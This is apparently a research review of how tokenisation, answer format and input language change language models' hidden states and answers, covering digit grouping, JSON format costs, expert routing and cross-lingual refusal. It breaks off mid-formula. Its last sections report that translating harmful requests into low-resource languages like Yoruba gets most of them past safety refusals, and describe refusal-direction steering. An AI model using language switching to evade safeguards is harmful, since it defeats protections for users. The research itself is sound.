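This is good evidence that grouping shapes the errors, but the reason is less clear. The mismatch that Singh and Strouse found cannot explain the repeating pattern by itself. The two numbers in each problem have the same length, and whatever that length is, about 60% of such random sums are one digit longer than the numbers added. The mismatch is therefore just as common at lengths divisible by three, where GPT-5 did best. Bie and colleagues suspect that the cause is the one- or two-digit token that ends a number of any other length.

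The models with one-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors, so the rhythm in the errors does not show that grouping digits in threes is worse overall. Longer tokens may reduce misalignment errors on average while concentrating them at certain lengths. But the models also differ in size and training data, among other things, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the tokeniser.

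Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, controlled for those differences by training models of 1.27 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenisers. One of her measures scores how well a tokeniser's boundaries match those of three-digit groups counted from the right. For numbers of more than three digits, grouping in threes from the left scores 1 if the length is divisible by three and 0 otherwise. Anyone with the tokeniser can therefore list the lengths at which its groups are misaligned, without running the model. But the score is a poor guide to a model's abilities. Across 19 models, a higher score was associated with better prediction of computer code, but in the language-focused models it was also associated with worse results on a grammar test. Meister attributes the grammar result largely to the algorithm that built the tokeniser, and the same confounder could affect the result for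 code.

### Why carry errors have no such rhythm

Close-carry errors behave more like independent events. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. About a fifth of columns produce a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. With an error rate of 2% per close carry, the model would get 0.98¹⁵, or 74%, of such sums right. Bie and colleagues found that this formula predicted fairly well how far each model got before its first carry error, although several models did better than predicted on the last close carry. These errors make accuracy decline gradually with length, without a break at any particular digit count.

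*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers an explanation for why borderline carries go wrong. It defines a quantity called the carry potential, which measures how strongly the columns to the right push towards a carry:

Φ = *r₁*/10 + *r₂*/100 + *r₃*/1000 + …

Here *r₁* is the sum of the two digits one column to the right, *r₂* the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 47 + 52, the tens column has a Φ of 0.9, so nothing carries. In 48 + 52, Φ is 1.0 and a 1 carries. If the model holds only a noisy version of Φ, a small error can push 0.9 past 1 and produce a false carry. Consistent with this, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B made most of their errors where Φ was close to a whole number. A column that adds up to 9 always gives a Φ between 0.9 and 1, and one that adds up to 10 gives a Φ between 1 and 1.1, so close carries are the cases where Φ is nearest to 1.

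The explanation does not extend to multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that it fitted the errors of Qwen3.5-2B worse than a flat line did. When that model got the tens digit wrong, it still got the parity right 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Gemma-4-E2B also has one-digit tokens but showed no such pattern, so a tokeniser alone does not determine which errors a model makes. But this comparison is weak, because Gemma got only 28.8% of the products right and may often have been guessing.

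### How output tokens change the task

A tokeniser also determines how much of an answer a model must produce at once. A model runs through all its layers once for each token it produces. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that Llama 3 must therefore work out all of 347 + 231 in a single run, because 578 is one token. Gemma 2 produces one digit per token, so it needs only the 5 in the first run and can leave the 7 and 8 for later runs.

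Training reinforces this difference because it scores a model one token at a time. If the correct answer, 578, is a single token, a model that outputs 579 gets no credit for the first two digits. With one-digit tokens, the model gets separate feedback on each digit. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) argues that output tokens therefore determine what a model learns to compute at each step.

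To test this, they trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers, splitting the inputs and the answers into tokens separately. They wrote every number with the units first, so that no digit of the answer depended on a carry from a later digit. They then trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer.

| Tokens in the input | Tokens in the answer | Correct answers | Digits of the answer that probes could read |
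|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | One digit | 100% | First only |
| Whole number | One digit | 98.6% | First only |
| One digit | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole number | Whole number | 85.3% | All three |

The accuracies are averages over the five best versions of each model. The probe results support the argument well, because the hidden state's contents depended on the answer's tokens and hardly at all on the input's. The accuracies support it less well, because although Baeumel and colleagues conclude that performance is largely independent of how the input is split, splitting the input raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9% among models that produced whole numbers.

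When numbers are written in the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the second, so the model has to look ahead. In models that output one digit at a time, switching to this order raised probe accuracy for the second digit from 0.11 to 0.29 when the input was also split into single digits, and from 0.12 to 0.69 when the input numbers were kept whole. Training still did not reward the model for working out the second digit while it produced the first, but the model needed part of the second digit to get the first one right.

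If the same principle holds for large models that group digits in threes, the work they do at each step varies with the length of the answer. They would produce a seven-digit answer in steps of three, three and one digits, and an eight-digit answer in three, three and two. The experiment did not test this because all its numbers had three digits. The evidence from large models is indirect, with Baeumel and colleagues citing the finding that models with multi-digit tokens develop separate pathways for hundreds, tens and units, while models with one-digit tokens develop a single pathway.

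Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers into tokens, and 83 compared models with different kinds of number tokens without mentioning the difference.

### What tools and longer reasoning change

Running code removes most of these errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script to add the numbers, and it was the only system Bie and colleagues tested whose accuracy did not drop substantially with length. It still made mistakes when it did not run code or when it miscopied the result.

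Longer reasoning also helps with long numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested newer models on 44 combinations of numerical task and number format, separating shorter numbers from longer ones. GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% on the shorter numbers and 40.2% on the longer ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.2% and 50.0%. Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored 92.5% and 63.4%. Extended reasoning raised its score on the longer numbers to 85.0%, but lowered its score on the shorter ones to 86.4% and used 21 times as many tokens. These averages cover many tasks and lengths, so they cannot show whether the three-digit pattern persists in models from 2026.

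Reasoning can also cause dips in accuracy that are unrelated to encoding. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 added binary numbers with a medium amount of reasoning. Depending on the format, 3% to 25% of its responses ran out of tokens before finishing, most often at intermediate lengths. A tester who saw only the accuracy curve could mistake the resulting dip for a regime switch. Counting unfinished answers separately helps distinguish the two.

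Reasoning also doesn't help equally with every numerical task. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models to count identical items in a list. They tested 77 models both with and without reasoning, and the median improvement from reasoning in how far a model could count was zero. They argue that reasoning helps when a model can write down intermediate results and find its place again, which is hard in a row of identical items. Long addition allows both, because a model can work through it column by column.

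### The missing link to hidden states

None of these studies connects the three-digit rhythm to a measured change in hidden states. Bie and colleagues studied only outputs, and the three models that showed the rhythm are closed, so outside researchers cannot inspect their hidden states. Cacioli found jumps in open models at 10 and 100, but Llama still uses one token per number there, so the grouping problem does not arise. *The Shape of Addition* relates carry errors to the geometry of hidden states, but its main examples, Qwen and Gemma, use one-digit tokens.

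Llama 3 would be a suitable model for closing this gap because its weights are public and its tokens hold up to three digits. Researchers could record its errors and hidden states on the same set of sums, using numbers of six to twelve digits. If grouping causes a regime switch, both should change at seven digits and return towards their earlier pattern at nine and twelve. Adding commas would provide a matched control, since it removes the misaligned groups without changing the numbers.

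## How a change of format alters processing and answers

Putting commas in a sum changes its written form but not its meaning. Asking for the answer in JSON rather than in a sentence, or as a letter from A to D, also changes form without changing meaning. The model's answer may differ even when such a request leaves every token of the question unchanged.

There are two main explanations for why a change of format alters a model's answers. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) call them representation shift and output mapping in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* Representation shift means the format changes how the model encodes the content, such as the urgency of a patient's symptoms. Output mapping means the encoding stays the same and the format changes how the model turns it into an answer. If output mapping is right, a probe trained on the content in one format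 should still work in another, but it would miss errors that arise later, when the model picks its answer.

Instructions can change a model's hidden states. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six open models the same texts or images under different instructions, such as naming a story's topic or its emotion. At the last token of the prompt, the hidden states for the two instructions differed very little in early layers and much more in late ones. They then fitted a formula that converts one set of hidden states into the other. When they swapped the converted states into a running model, its answers moved towards those it gives under the other instruction. However, these instructions asked different questions, not the same question in two formats. The model is also already preparing its answer at the last token, so a change there could reflect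 either a different encoding of the input or preparation for a different answer.

A small change of format can also affect which of two available answers a model favours. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a replication study, used prompts that state a false fact and then begin the same sentence again. The model can either copy the false fact or recall the true one. When the study replaced the repeated sentence with a question, the two options became almost equal in GPT-2, and Pythia came to favour the true fact. Llama changed least. This looks more like output mapping, since the models could give either answer in both formats.

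### Sixty triage cases in two formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the two explanations on a task where the answer format had already caused a dispute. In one benchmark, a model underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergency cases when it had to answer with a letter. A replication with free-text answers produced substantially different results.

The new study used 60 cases in which a patient describes symptoms and asks how soon to seek care. The options were to monitor at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see one within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department (D). Half of the cases had two acceptable answers. In the multiple-choice version, 50 to 60 tokens of instructions and options followed the case. The free-text version had the same case, character for character, and nothing after it. Two other language models matched each free-text answer to one of the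 four options.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, multiple choice | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Correct, multiple choice with shuffled options | 69.8% | 76.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct, free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| AUROC for urgency in the case text, multiple choice / free text | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 |
| AUROC for urgency at the last token, multiple choice / free text | 0.871 / 0.879 | 0.836 / 0.796 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

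Free text helped the smallest model and hurt the other two, although Qwen's difference was well within what chance could produce. A repeat of the comparison with the cases rewritten as structured notes gave smaller differences with the same signs, and none was statistically significant.

In 14 cases, the smallest model was right in free text but wrong in multiple choice, and in 13 of these it had chosen B when C was acceptable. To check whether it favored the letter B, the researchers tried all 23 other ways of assigning the letters to the options. The model chose the same recommendation 64.5% of the time but the same letter only 22.4% of the time, slightly below chance. Shuffling the letters also raised its multiple-choice accuracy to about the free-text level. Most of this model's apparent format effect therefore came from one particular assignment of letters, combined with its preference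 for certain recommendations. In the other two models, multiple choice stayed 5 to 7 points ahead of free text even after shuffling.

### What the models encoded about each case

To look inside the models, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites a hidden state *h* as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a₁d₁* + *a₂d₂* + *a₃d₃* + …

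Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *a* is the strength of that direction in this hidden state, and *b* is a constant. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical token has 57 active directions out of 16,384. The directions are called features, and researchers can often work out what a feature responds to by looking at the words that activate it most. The rewriting has an error of about 14% for the Gemma models and 34% for Qwen.

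The researchers picked three features per layer that responded to medical text and rarely to anything else. In the late layers they focused on, these features peaked inside the case text at least 98% of the time in both formats. At the last token of the multiple-choice prompt, where the model produces its answer letter, all three were inactive in all 60 cases.

Medical features show only that the model has detected a medical topic, so the researchers also trained probes to predict urgency, defined as whether D was an acceptable answer. Probes on the case text separated urgent cases from the rest with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. Probes at the last token performed worse, and in Qwen they did no better than chance.

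The agreement between formats in the case text is weaker evidence than it looks. The multiple-choice instructions came after the case, and these models process tokens left to right (causal masking), so the instructions could not affect the hidden states of the case text. The urgency probes for the two formats therefore used almost identical data, and their AUROCs had to be almost the same.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out this problem and ran checks on the medical features. Within the case text alone, both the medical features and a random set of other features were nearly identical across formats, as expected under causal masking. Across the whole prompt, the medical features barely changed, but the random features changed considerably because they tended to peak in the answer options. This difference persisted when the researchers redrew the random set 1,000 times.

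These checks show that the selected medical features respond to the case and largely ignore the answer options. They can't show that format leaves the encoding of the case unchanged, because the case came before the instructions in this layout, so the instructions could not affect its encoding. Testing for a representation shift would require putting the instructions before the case, which the study did only for the predictions described below. The result for the medical features also depends on depth. In two earlier layers of Gemma 3 12B, the selected features changed no less than the random ones, and clearly more in one of those layers, so the researchers limit their conclusion to late layers.

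The weakening at the last token fits output mapping, but it doesn't explain the difference in answers, because urgency became harder to read by a similar amount in both formats. Qwen also got 75% of the multiple-choice cases right even though the probe could not read urgency at that token, so the information must have reached its answer in a form the probe missed or in a later layer. In free text, the model settles on a recommendation after the last token of the prompt, since it can write several sentences first.

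Two further measurements suggest that the answer options dominate the hidden state at the last token. One used a tool that turns the hidden states of Gemma 3 12B into short English descriptions. Every description was mainly about medicine at the end of the case text, but mainly about the quiz format, with medicine second, at the last token of the multiple-choice prompt. The other estimated how strongly each feature pushed the model towards each answer letter. Features that peaked in the instructions and options accounted for more than 91% of the total push in both Gemma models, and the three medical features for none. This estimate ignores the remaining layers, and three features are a tiny part of what a model encodes about medicine.

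It is less clear whether any of this is a regime switch. In the Gemma models, the 20 most active features at the last token had almost no overlap between formats. But one prompt ended with a list of options and the other with a patient's question, and any two different endings could produce different features. A matched control would be to add 50 to 60 tokens of other text to the free-text prompt and measure how much the features change.

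### Predicting which answers would change

Hidden states in one format partly predicted which cases would change between right and wrong in another, which is the study's most useful result for monitoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 4B's hidden state at the last token. The late-layer probes had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78 for a switch from multiple choice to free text, and 0.71 to 0.75 for the reverse. The AUROC was highest, at 0.78 to 0.80, when structured notes replaced the patient's own words and the answer stayed multiple choice.

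These figures are uncertain because they come from one model and 60 cases, of which only about 17 changed correctness between multiple choice and free text. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.78 with 17 positive and 43 negative cases has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.64 to 0.92. The researchers guarded against overfitting by predicting each case from the other 59. They also checked each result against 1,000 random reassignments of the labels, which gave p-values between 0.004 and 0.023 for these three changes.

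But they tested ten layers with each of twelve changes of format or style, making 120 combinations. If the probes had no predictive power, about six of these would have had a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The strong results cluster in the late layers, which makes a fluke less likely, but neighbouring layers hold similar hidden states, so their results aren't independent confirmations.

It is also unclear what the probes detected. Of the ten cases whose only acceptable answer was C, the model got eight wrong in multiple choice and right in free text. A probe that detected only this type of case would find nearly half of the changes without detecting anything about format. The predictions also depended on the layout of the prompt. Moving the multiple-choice instructions to the beginning slightly improved prediction of the switch to free text, but prediction of the switch to structured notes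 got worse and was no longer statistically significant.

Attempts to control the answers failed. In one experiment, the researchers removed the three features most closely aligned with the difference between formats. In another, they subtracted up to four times the average difference between the formats from the hidden states. These interventions changed at most two of the 60 multiple-choice answers, both from C to B in cases where either was acceptable.

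This is weak evidence that the targeted directions don't matter, because the interventions were small. Removing the features took away about 0.4% of the size of a typical hidden state, and the strongest subtraction was about 7%. Neither intervention used the directions the prediction probes learned, so the study does not test whether those directions influence the answer. The researchers plan to copy whole hidden states between formats, which would be a stronger test.

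Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, compared prediction and control more fairly. They gave three models the same multiple-choice questions with either a sound or an image as the input, and looked for differing answers. In the hidden state at the answer token, they found three directions from which a probe could read the model's answer, and two others that helped predict whether the answers to the sound and the image would differ. Pushing the hidden state along the answer directions often changed the answer, but a push of the same size along the predictive directions had no more effect than one in random directions.

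Cho and Park also created disagreement by pushing along the answer directions for only one type of input. When they applied the same push to both types, the answers mostly still agreed. So a signal can predict that two answers will differ without causing the difference. A monitor could still use such a signal to flag likely errors, but correcting them would require finding a different signal.

### What structured output costs

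Most deployed systems request structured output such as JSON so that other software can read the answer. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how much accuracy ten models lost when asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX.

They separated two possible causes, the request for a format in the prompt and software that blocks every token that would break the format. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60% to "The", 30% to an opening brace and 10% to "So", but the answer must start with a brace. The software sets the other two probabilities to zero and rescales the brace's to 100%. Blocking tokens this way guarantees valid JSON but may change the model's answer.

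Lee and colleagues found that, for the six open models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by a further 1.6. They compared 72 combinations of model, task and format, and found statistically significant effects in 39. In 36 of these, the effect appeared even when the format was requested but not enforced.

Individual answers changed much more than average accuracy did. When the prompt requested a format, average accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%, but about 24% of previously correct answers became wrong. This implies that about 15% of all answers went from right to wrong and about 11% went from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs.

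Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the loss. When the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second step, 42 of the 72 comparisons improved and two worsened. When it reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing its formatted answer, 43 improved and 11 worsened. The scratchpad result is better evidence about the cause, because the prompt still contained the format request while the model was reasoning. If the request had badly distorted the encoding of the question, the scratchpad reasoning should have been worse too. This favours output mapping as the cause of the loss, although the extra reasoning might also have made up for a distorted encoding.

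Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about requests and enforcement. On 200 grade-school maths problems, requesting JSON raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 90.9% to 95.1%, and enforcing it lowered accuracy only to 93.9%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the request lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and enforcement lowered it by another 25.3.

Part of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks and models. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, but on harder problems, and requesting JSON lowered its accuracy on competition maths by 9.1 points. They didn't test Llama, which accounts for most of the contrast in Verma's results. How much requesting a format lowers accuracy, compared with enforcing it, may vary between models.

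Verma also gives an example of a false format effect. In the first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% without any format because its reasoning mode was on and its answers were cut off at the length limit. Like GPT-5's unfinished sums, the low score could easily be mistaken for a change in ability.

### Lost room for reasoning

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a format does harm when it competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity. An easy task leaves capacity to spare, and a hard one does not. A long JSON prompt might also do harm just because it is long, so Fan wrote a matched control that asked for the same steps in ordinary prose. These are the results on hard maths problems:

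| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of the accuracy drop in Haiku and GPT-4o-mini appears only with JSON, so prompt length is not the main cause. The two models failed for different reasons. Haiku hit the 2,048-token limit in 49% of its JSON answers, and when Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's accuracy recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it hardly helped.

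Fan attributes GPT-4o-mini's loss of accuracy to having to track brackets, fields and quotation marks while solving the problem. Two findings support this. Accuracy fell from 58.3% with a simple JSON layout to 36.3% with the most elaborate one, and most of the loss disappeared when the model reasoned first and wrote the JSON afterwards. But the elaborate layout combined a longer prompt, more fields and deeper nesting, so it's hard to say which of these lowered accuracy. All the models in the study are also closed, so Fan could not check whether formatting and problem-solving compete inside them.

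The largest drop in accuracy came from forced function calls, in which the model must return only the values that a program needs. GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% to 10%. Its answers shrank from 752 tokens to 328, and it could not write out its reasoning before the function call. When the call was optional, the model mostly answered in ordinary text and scored 57%. The loss of visible reasoning is enough to explain this drop, without any change in how the model encoded the problem.

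Fan presents these results as a challenge to Lee and colleagues, who found that three recent closed models, including Haiku, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only requested a format. For Haiku, the findings mostly agree once we account for the JSON layout. On maths problems, Lee and colleagues asked for just the reasoning and the answer. With a similarly simple layout in Fan's tests, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly higher than without JSON. It lost accuracy only with an elaborate layout, mainly because of the token limit.

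There is little evidence from stronger models. On 133 competition problems, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON. It missed ten problems that it had solved without JSON and solved three that it had missed, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.092).

The claim that Sonnet is unaffected is also shaky. Sonnet scored 93% with the most elaborate layout in an early test, but 60% and 63% in two later runs. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's serving system, because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. Yet a general change should have affected other prompts too. Whatever the cause, a user who had tested Sonnet with this layout once would have had no warning of the later drop.

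### Format effects without reasoning

Competition for capacity can't explain every effect of format. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave models requests that need no reasoning, such as "Name a tree" or "Pick a word". Each model replied with one word, either as plain text or inside a short piece of JSON.

Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were relative to the other models' answers. An answer with probability *p* among the other models' answers has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* bits, so rarer answers score higher. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in plain text to 1.58 in JSON, a modest shift towards popular answers that corresponds to a rise in probability from about 29% to 33%. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when tested individually, and all six gave more popular answers in JSON.

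Changing the format could completely change individual answers. When naming a colour, Claude Fable 5 never said "cerulean" in 20 plain-text replies but said it in all 20 JSON replies. When asked for a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra said "mango" every time in plain text and "apple" every time in JSON. Fable 5 also said "mango" in plain text, but still did so in 19 of 20 JSON replies. Two models that give the same answer in one format can therefore give different answers in another.

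The effect depended on the format. XML narrowed the answers about as much as JSON, while YAML and CSV had no clear effect. Plain square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. This counts against the idea that any extra formatting makes answers more conventional. Parikh suspects that the main cause is training for tool use, in which models learn to give answers in JSON and XML. Enforcing JSON as well as requesting it narrowed the answers by only another 0.03 bits. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that the request matters most.

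None of these answers is wrong, so they are evidence of a change in behaviour rather than a failure. Parikh put the format request after the question, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues did with their answer options. In a model with causal masking, the tokens of "Name a color" have the same hidden states whether the prompt goes on to ask for plain text or JSON. The processing that leads to "cerulean" can therefore diverge only once the model reaches the format request.

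## How a change of language alters routing, representation and refusal

Translating a question replaces nearly all of its tokens, whereas a format request at the end of a prompt leaves the question's hidden states unchanged. The hidden states for an English question and its Hindi translation therefore differ from the first layer. The open questions are how far into the network this difference lasts and whether behaviour learned mainly in English, such as refusing harmful requests, carries over to other languages.

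### Shared representations in the middle layers

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced prompts through the 19 layers of Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major languages of India. At each layer, they trained a probe to identify which of six languages a prompt was in. Its accuracy was 99.6% at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% by chance. So language is much harder to read in the middle of the network than near either end, but the probe still does better than chance there.

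A common interpretation is that early layers convert words into meanings shared across languages, middle layers work on those meanings, and late layers turn the result back into words. The shared middle layers may lean towards English. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 90% to 95% of that reasoning was in the English script even when the prompts were in Indian languages.

Language probes can miss a switch that developers planted during training. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), a trigger phrase changed a model's output from English to French, but probes still classified many of the model's later hidden states as English.

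### How a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens

Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router scores every expert using the token's hidden state and selects those with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another such model, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight in each layer per token.

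Routing makes some changes in processing discrete. If the router picks the top eight experts for each token, and the eighth and ninth score 2.31 and 2.30, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap them, so that different weights process the token. Anyone who runs the model can log the chosen experts without training a probe. Evidence of a regime switch has to come from how often the router picks each expert over many tokens. One changed expert is not a regime switch, because the router's choices vary from token to token within a single sentence.

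Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, compared these frequencies using Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *pᵢ* be expert *i*'s share of the router's choices for English text at some layer, *qᵢ* its share for Hindi text, and *mᵢ* the average of the two. The divergence is

*JSD* = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

where an expert with a share of zero adds nothing to that sum. The result is 0 if both languages use the experts in the same proportions and 1 if they have no experts in common. Here is an invented example with four experts:

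| Expert | Early layer, English | Early layer, Hindi | Middle layer, English | Middle layer, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 0% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

In the early layer, every expert's average share is 25%. Experts B and C add nothing to the divergence, because their shares equal the average. Expert A adds ½ × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.25, and D adds the same amount from the Hindi side. The total is 0.5. The same calculation for the middle layer gives about 0.017.

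Routers tend to concentrate on fewer experts in later layers, which by itself changes how large the divergence can get. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) correct for this by dividing the divergence by log₂*E* − *H*, the largest value it can take when there are *E* experts and the two distributions have average entropy *H*. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over the experts. In the example, the divisor is 0.5 for the early layer and about 0.091 for the middle one, so the corrected values are 1 and 0.19. The correction reduces the early layer's divergence from about 29 times the middle layer's to about five times. Anyone comparing published figures therefore needs to know whether they have been corrected.

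### The U-shaped pattern across layers

Bandarkar and colleagues measured the corrected divergence in four models, using English texts that translators had put into 12 other languages. They averaged the router's probabilities over each text instead of counting how often it selected each expert. The divergence from English usually followed a U shape across the layers, high in the first and last and low in between.

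| Model | Experts per layer | Experts used per token | Divergence from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | Clear U |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | Clear U, higher in the first layers than in the last |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 2 | U only if the first two layers are left out |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | U for French and Chinese, but not for most languages |

In its first layer, Phi-3.5-MoE sent text in every language to the same few experts. Bandarkar and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that training may have failed to spread the work evenly across experts. OLMoE's developers trained it for English only, but it can handle a few other languages, including French and Chinese. Divergence stayed high throughout for Bambara, which all four models understand very poorly. The dip in the middle layers therefore seems to depend on how well the model has learned the language, since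 the architecture alone does not produce it.

The two ends of the U are less surprising. Early routing depends heavily on the token itself, and English and Hindi share few tokens. In the last layers, the model is about to produce words in one language or the other.

None of this work includes the control suggested at the start, which would compare a translation with an English paraphrase. Bandarkar and colleagues ran a related comparison, between general English text and English text about maths or medicine. Routing diverged less than it did between languages, and the divergence was highest in the middle layers. The U is therefore not simply how routers respond to any change of text. A log of middle-layer routing may also be more sensitive to a change of topic than one would guess from the language results.

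In *RA-MoE*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the U-shaped pattern again in three models, this time on maths, logic and general-knowledge tasks in six languages.

### Whether English-like routing improves answers

Models tend to answer more accurately in languages whose middle-layer routing resembles that of English. Bandarkar and colleagues compared each language's divergence from English routing with each model's accuracy on reading questions about the same texts. In OLMoE, the correlation was between −0.80 and −0.95 in every middle layer. It was weakest in GPT-OSS-20B, at −0.40 to −0.60. Deng and colleagues saw the same tendency on their tasks. The correlation could arise even if routing causes no errors, because a lack of training data in a language might lead to both unusual routing and poor answers.

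To test for a causal effect, Bandarkar and colleagues found the experts that English maths problems use unusually often. They then raised those experts' scores in the middle layers while the models solved maths problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS-20B. English accuracy fell slightly in all three, so the change did not improve maths ability in general. Extending the change to layers slightly outside the middle made the results worse.

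The gains are small, though, and each model needed its own settings. When Deng and colleagues tried the method on three other models, average accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. They gained more by taking questions that a model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, and training it to route the translated versions more like the English ones. This beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.0 points in OLMoE and 2.5 points in Qwen1.5-MoE.

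Blocking experts had a much larger effect than steering towards them. Chen and colleagues looked for experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that were active mainly for a single language, then stopped the router from choosing them. Averaged over eight languages, accuracy on maths problems in the affected language fell from 84.5% to 73.1% with blocking in early layers and to 78.4% in late layers. With blocking in the middle layers, it fell only to 83.6%. Accuracy fell most in Swahili, from 54.8% to 6.8% with early blocking. Early blocking damaged the model's understanding of the question, while late blocking made it mix languages in its answer.

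This is good evidence that the language-specific experts at both ends of the network are necessary. The evidence that the middle layers work independently of language is weaker, because those layers contain fewer single-language experts, so blocking those experts removed less of the network.

Swahili and Bengali inputs were routed to single-language experts more than German or French inputs were, yet accuracy on them was lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that accuracy is higher in the better-resourced languages because experts shared with English and Chinese can process them. If so, a separate regime for a language is more likely a sign of weak support than of special expertise.

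### Refusal directions that transfer between languages

Developers do most safety training in English, so refusal is a natural place to look for failures at a language boundary. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages and gave them to three open models. The models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of the requests in English and 57% to 83% in Yoruba. In most of the other languages, compliance rates were much closer to those in English.

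Wang and colleagues then compared refusal directions. A refusal direction is the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, and moving a model's hidden states along it raises or lowers the chance of refusal. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel. Adding the English, German or Thai direction cut compliance with harmful prompts to near zero in most languages, but in Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction reduced compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

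If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain why refusal fails in some of them. Wang and colleagues found that hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Poor separation may contribute to the failures, but this score does not predict which languages they occur in.

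### A weakened signal or an unused one

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about why refusal fails in other languages. In one, most of the English safety signal is missing in those languages, while in the other the signal is present but later parts of the network fail to act on it.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and calculated a harmful-minus-safe direction for each language, with their main results coming from layer 16. They then measured how much of the English direction each language retained:

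retained share = (*r*_English · *r*_language) ÷ (*r*_English · *r*_English)

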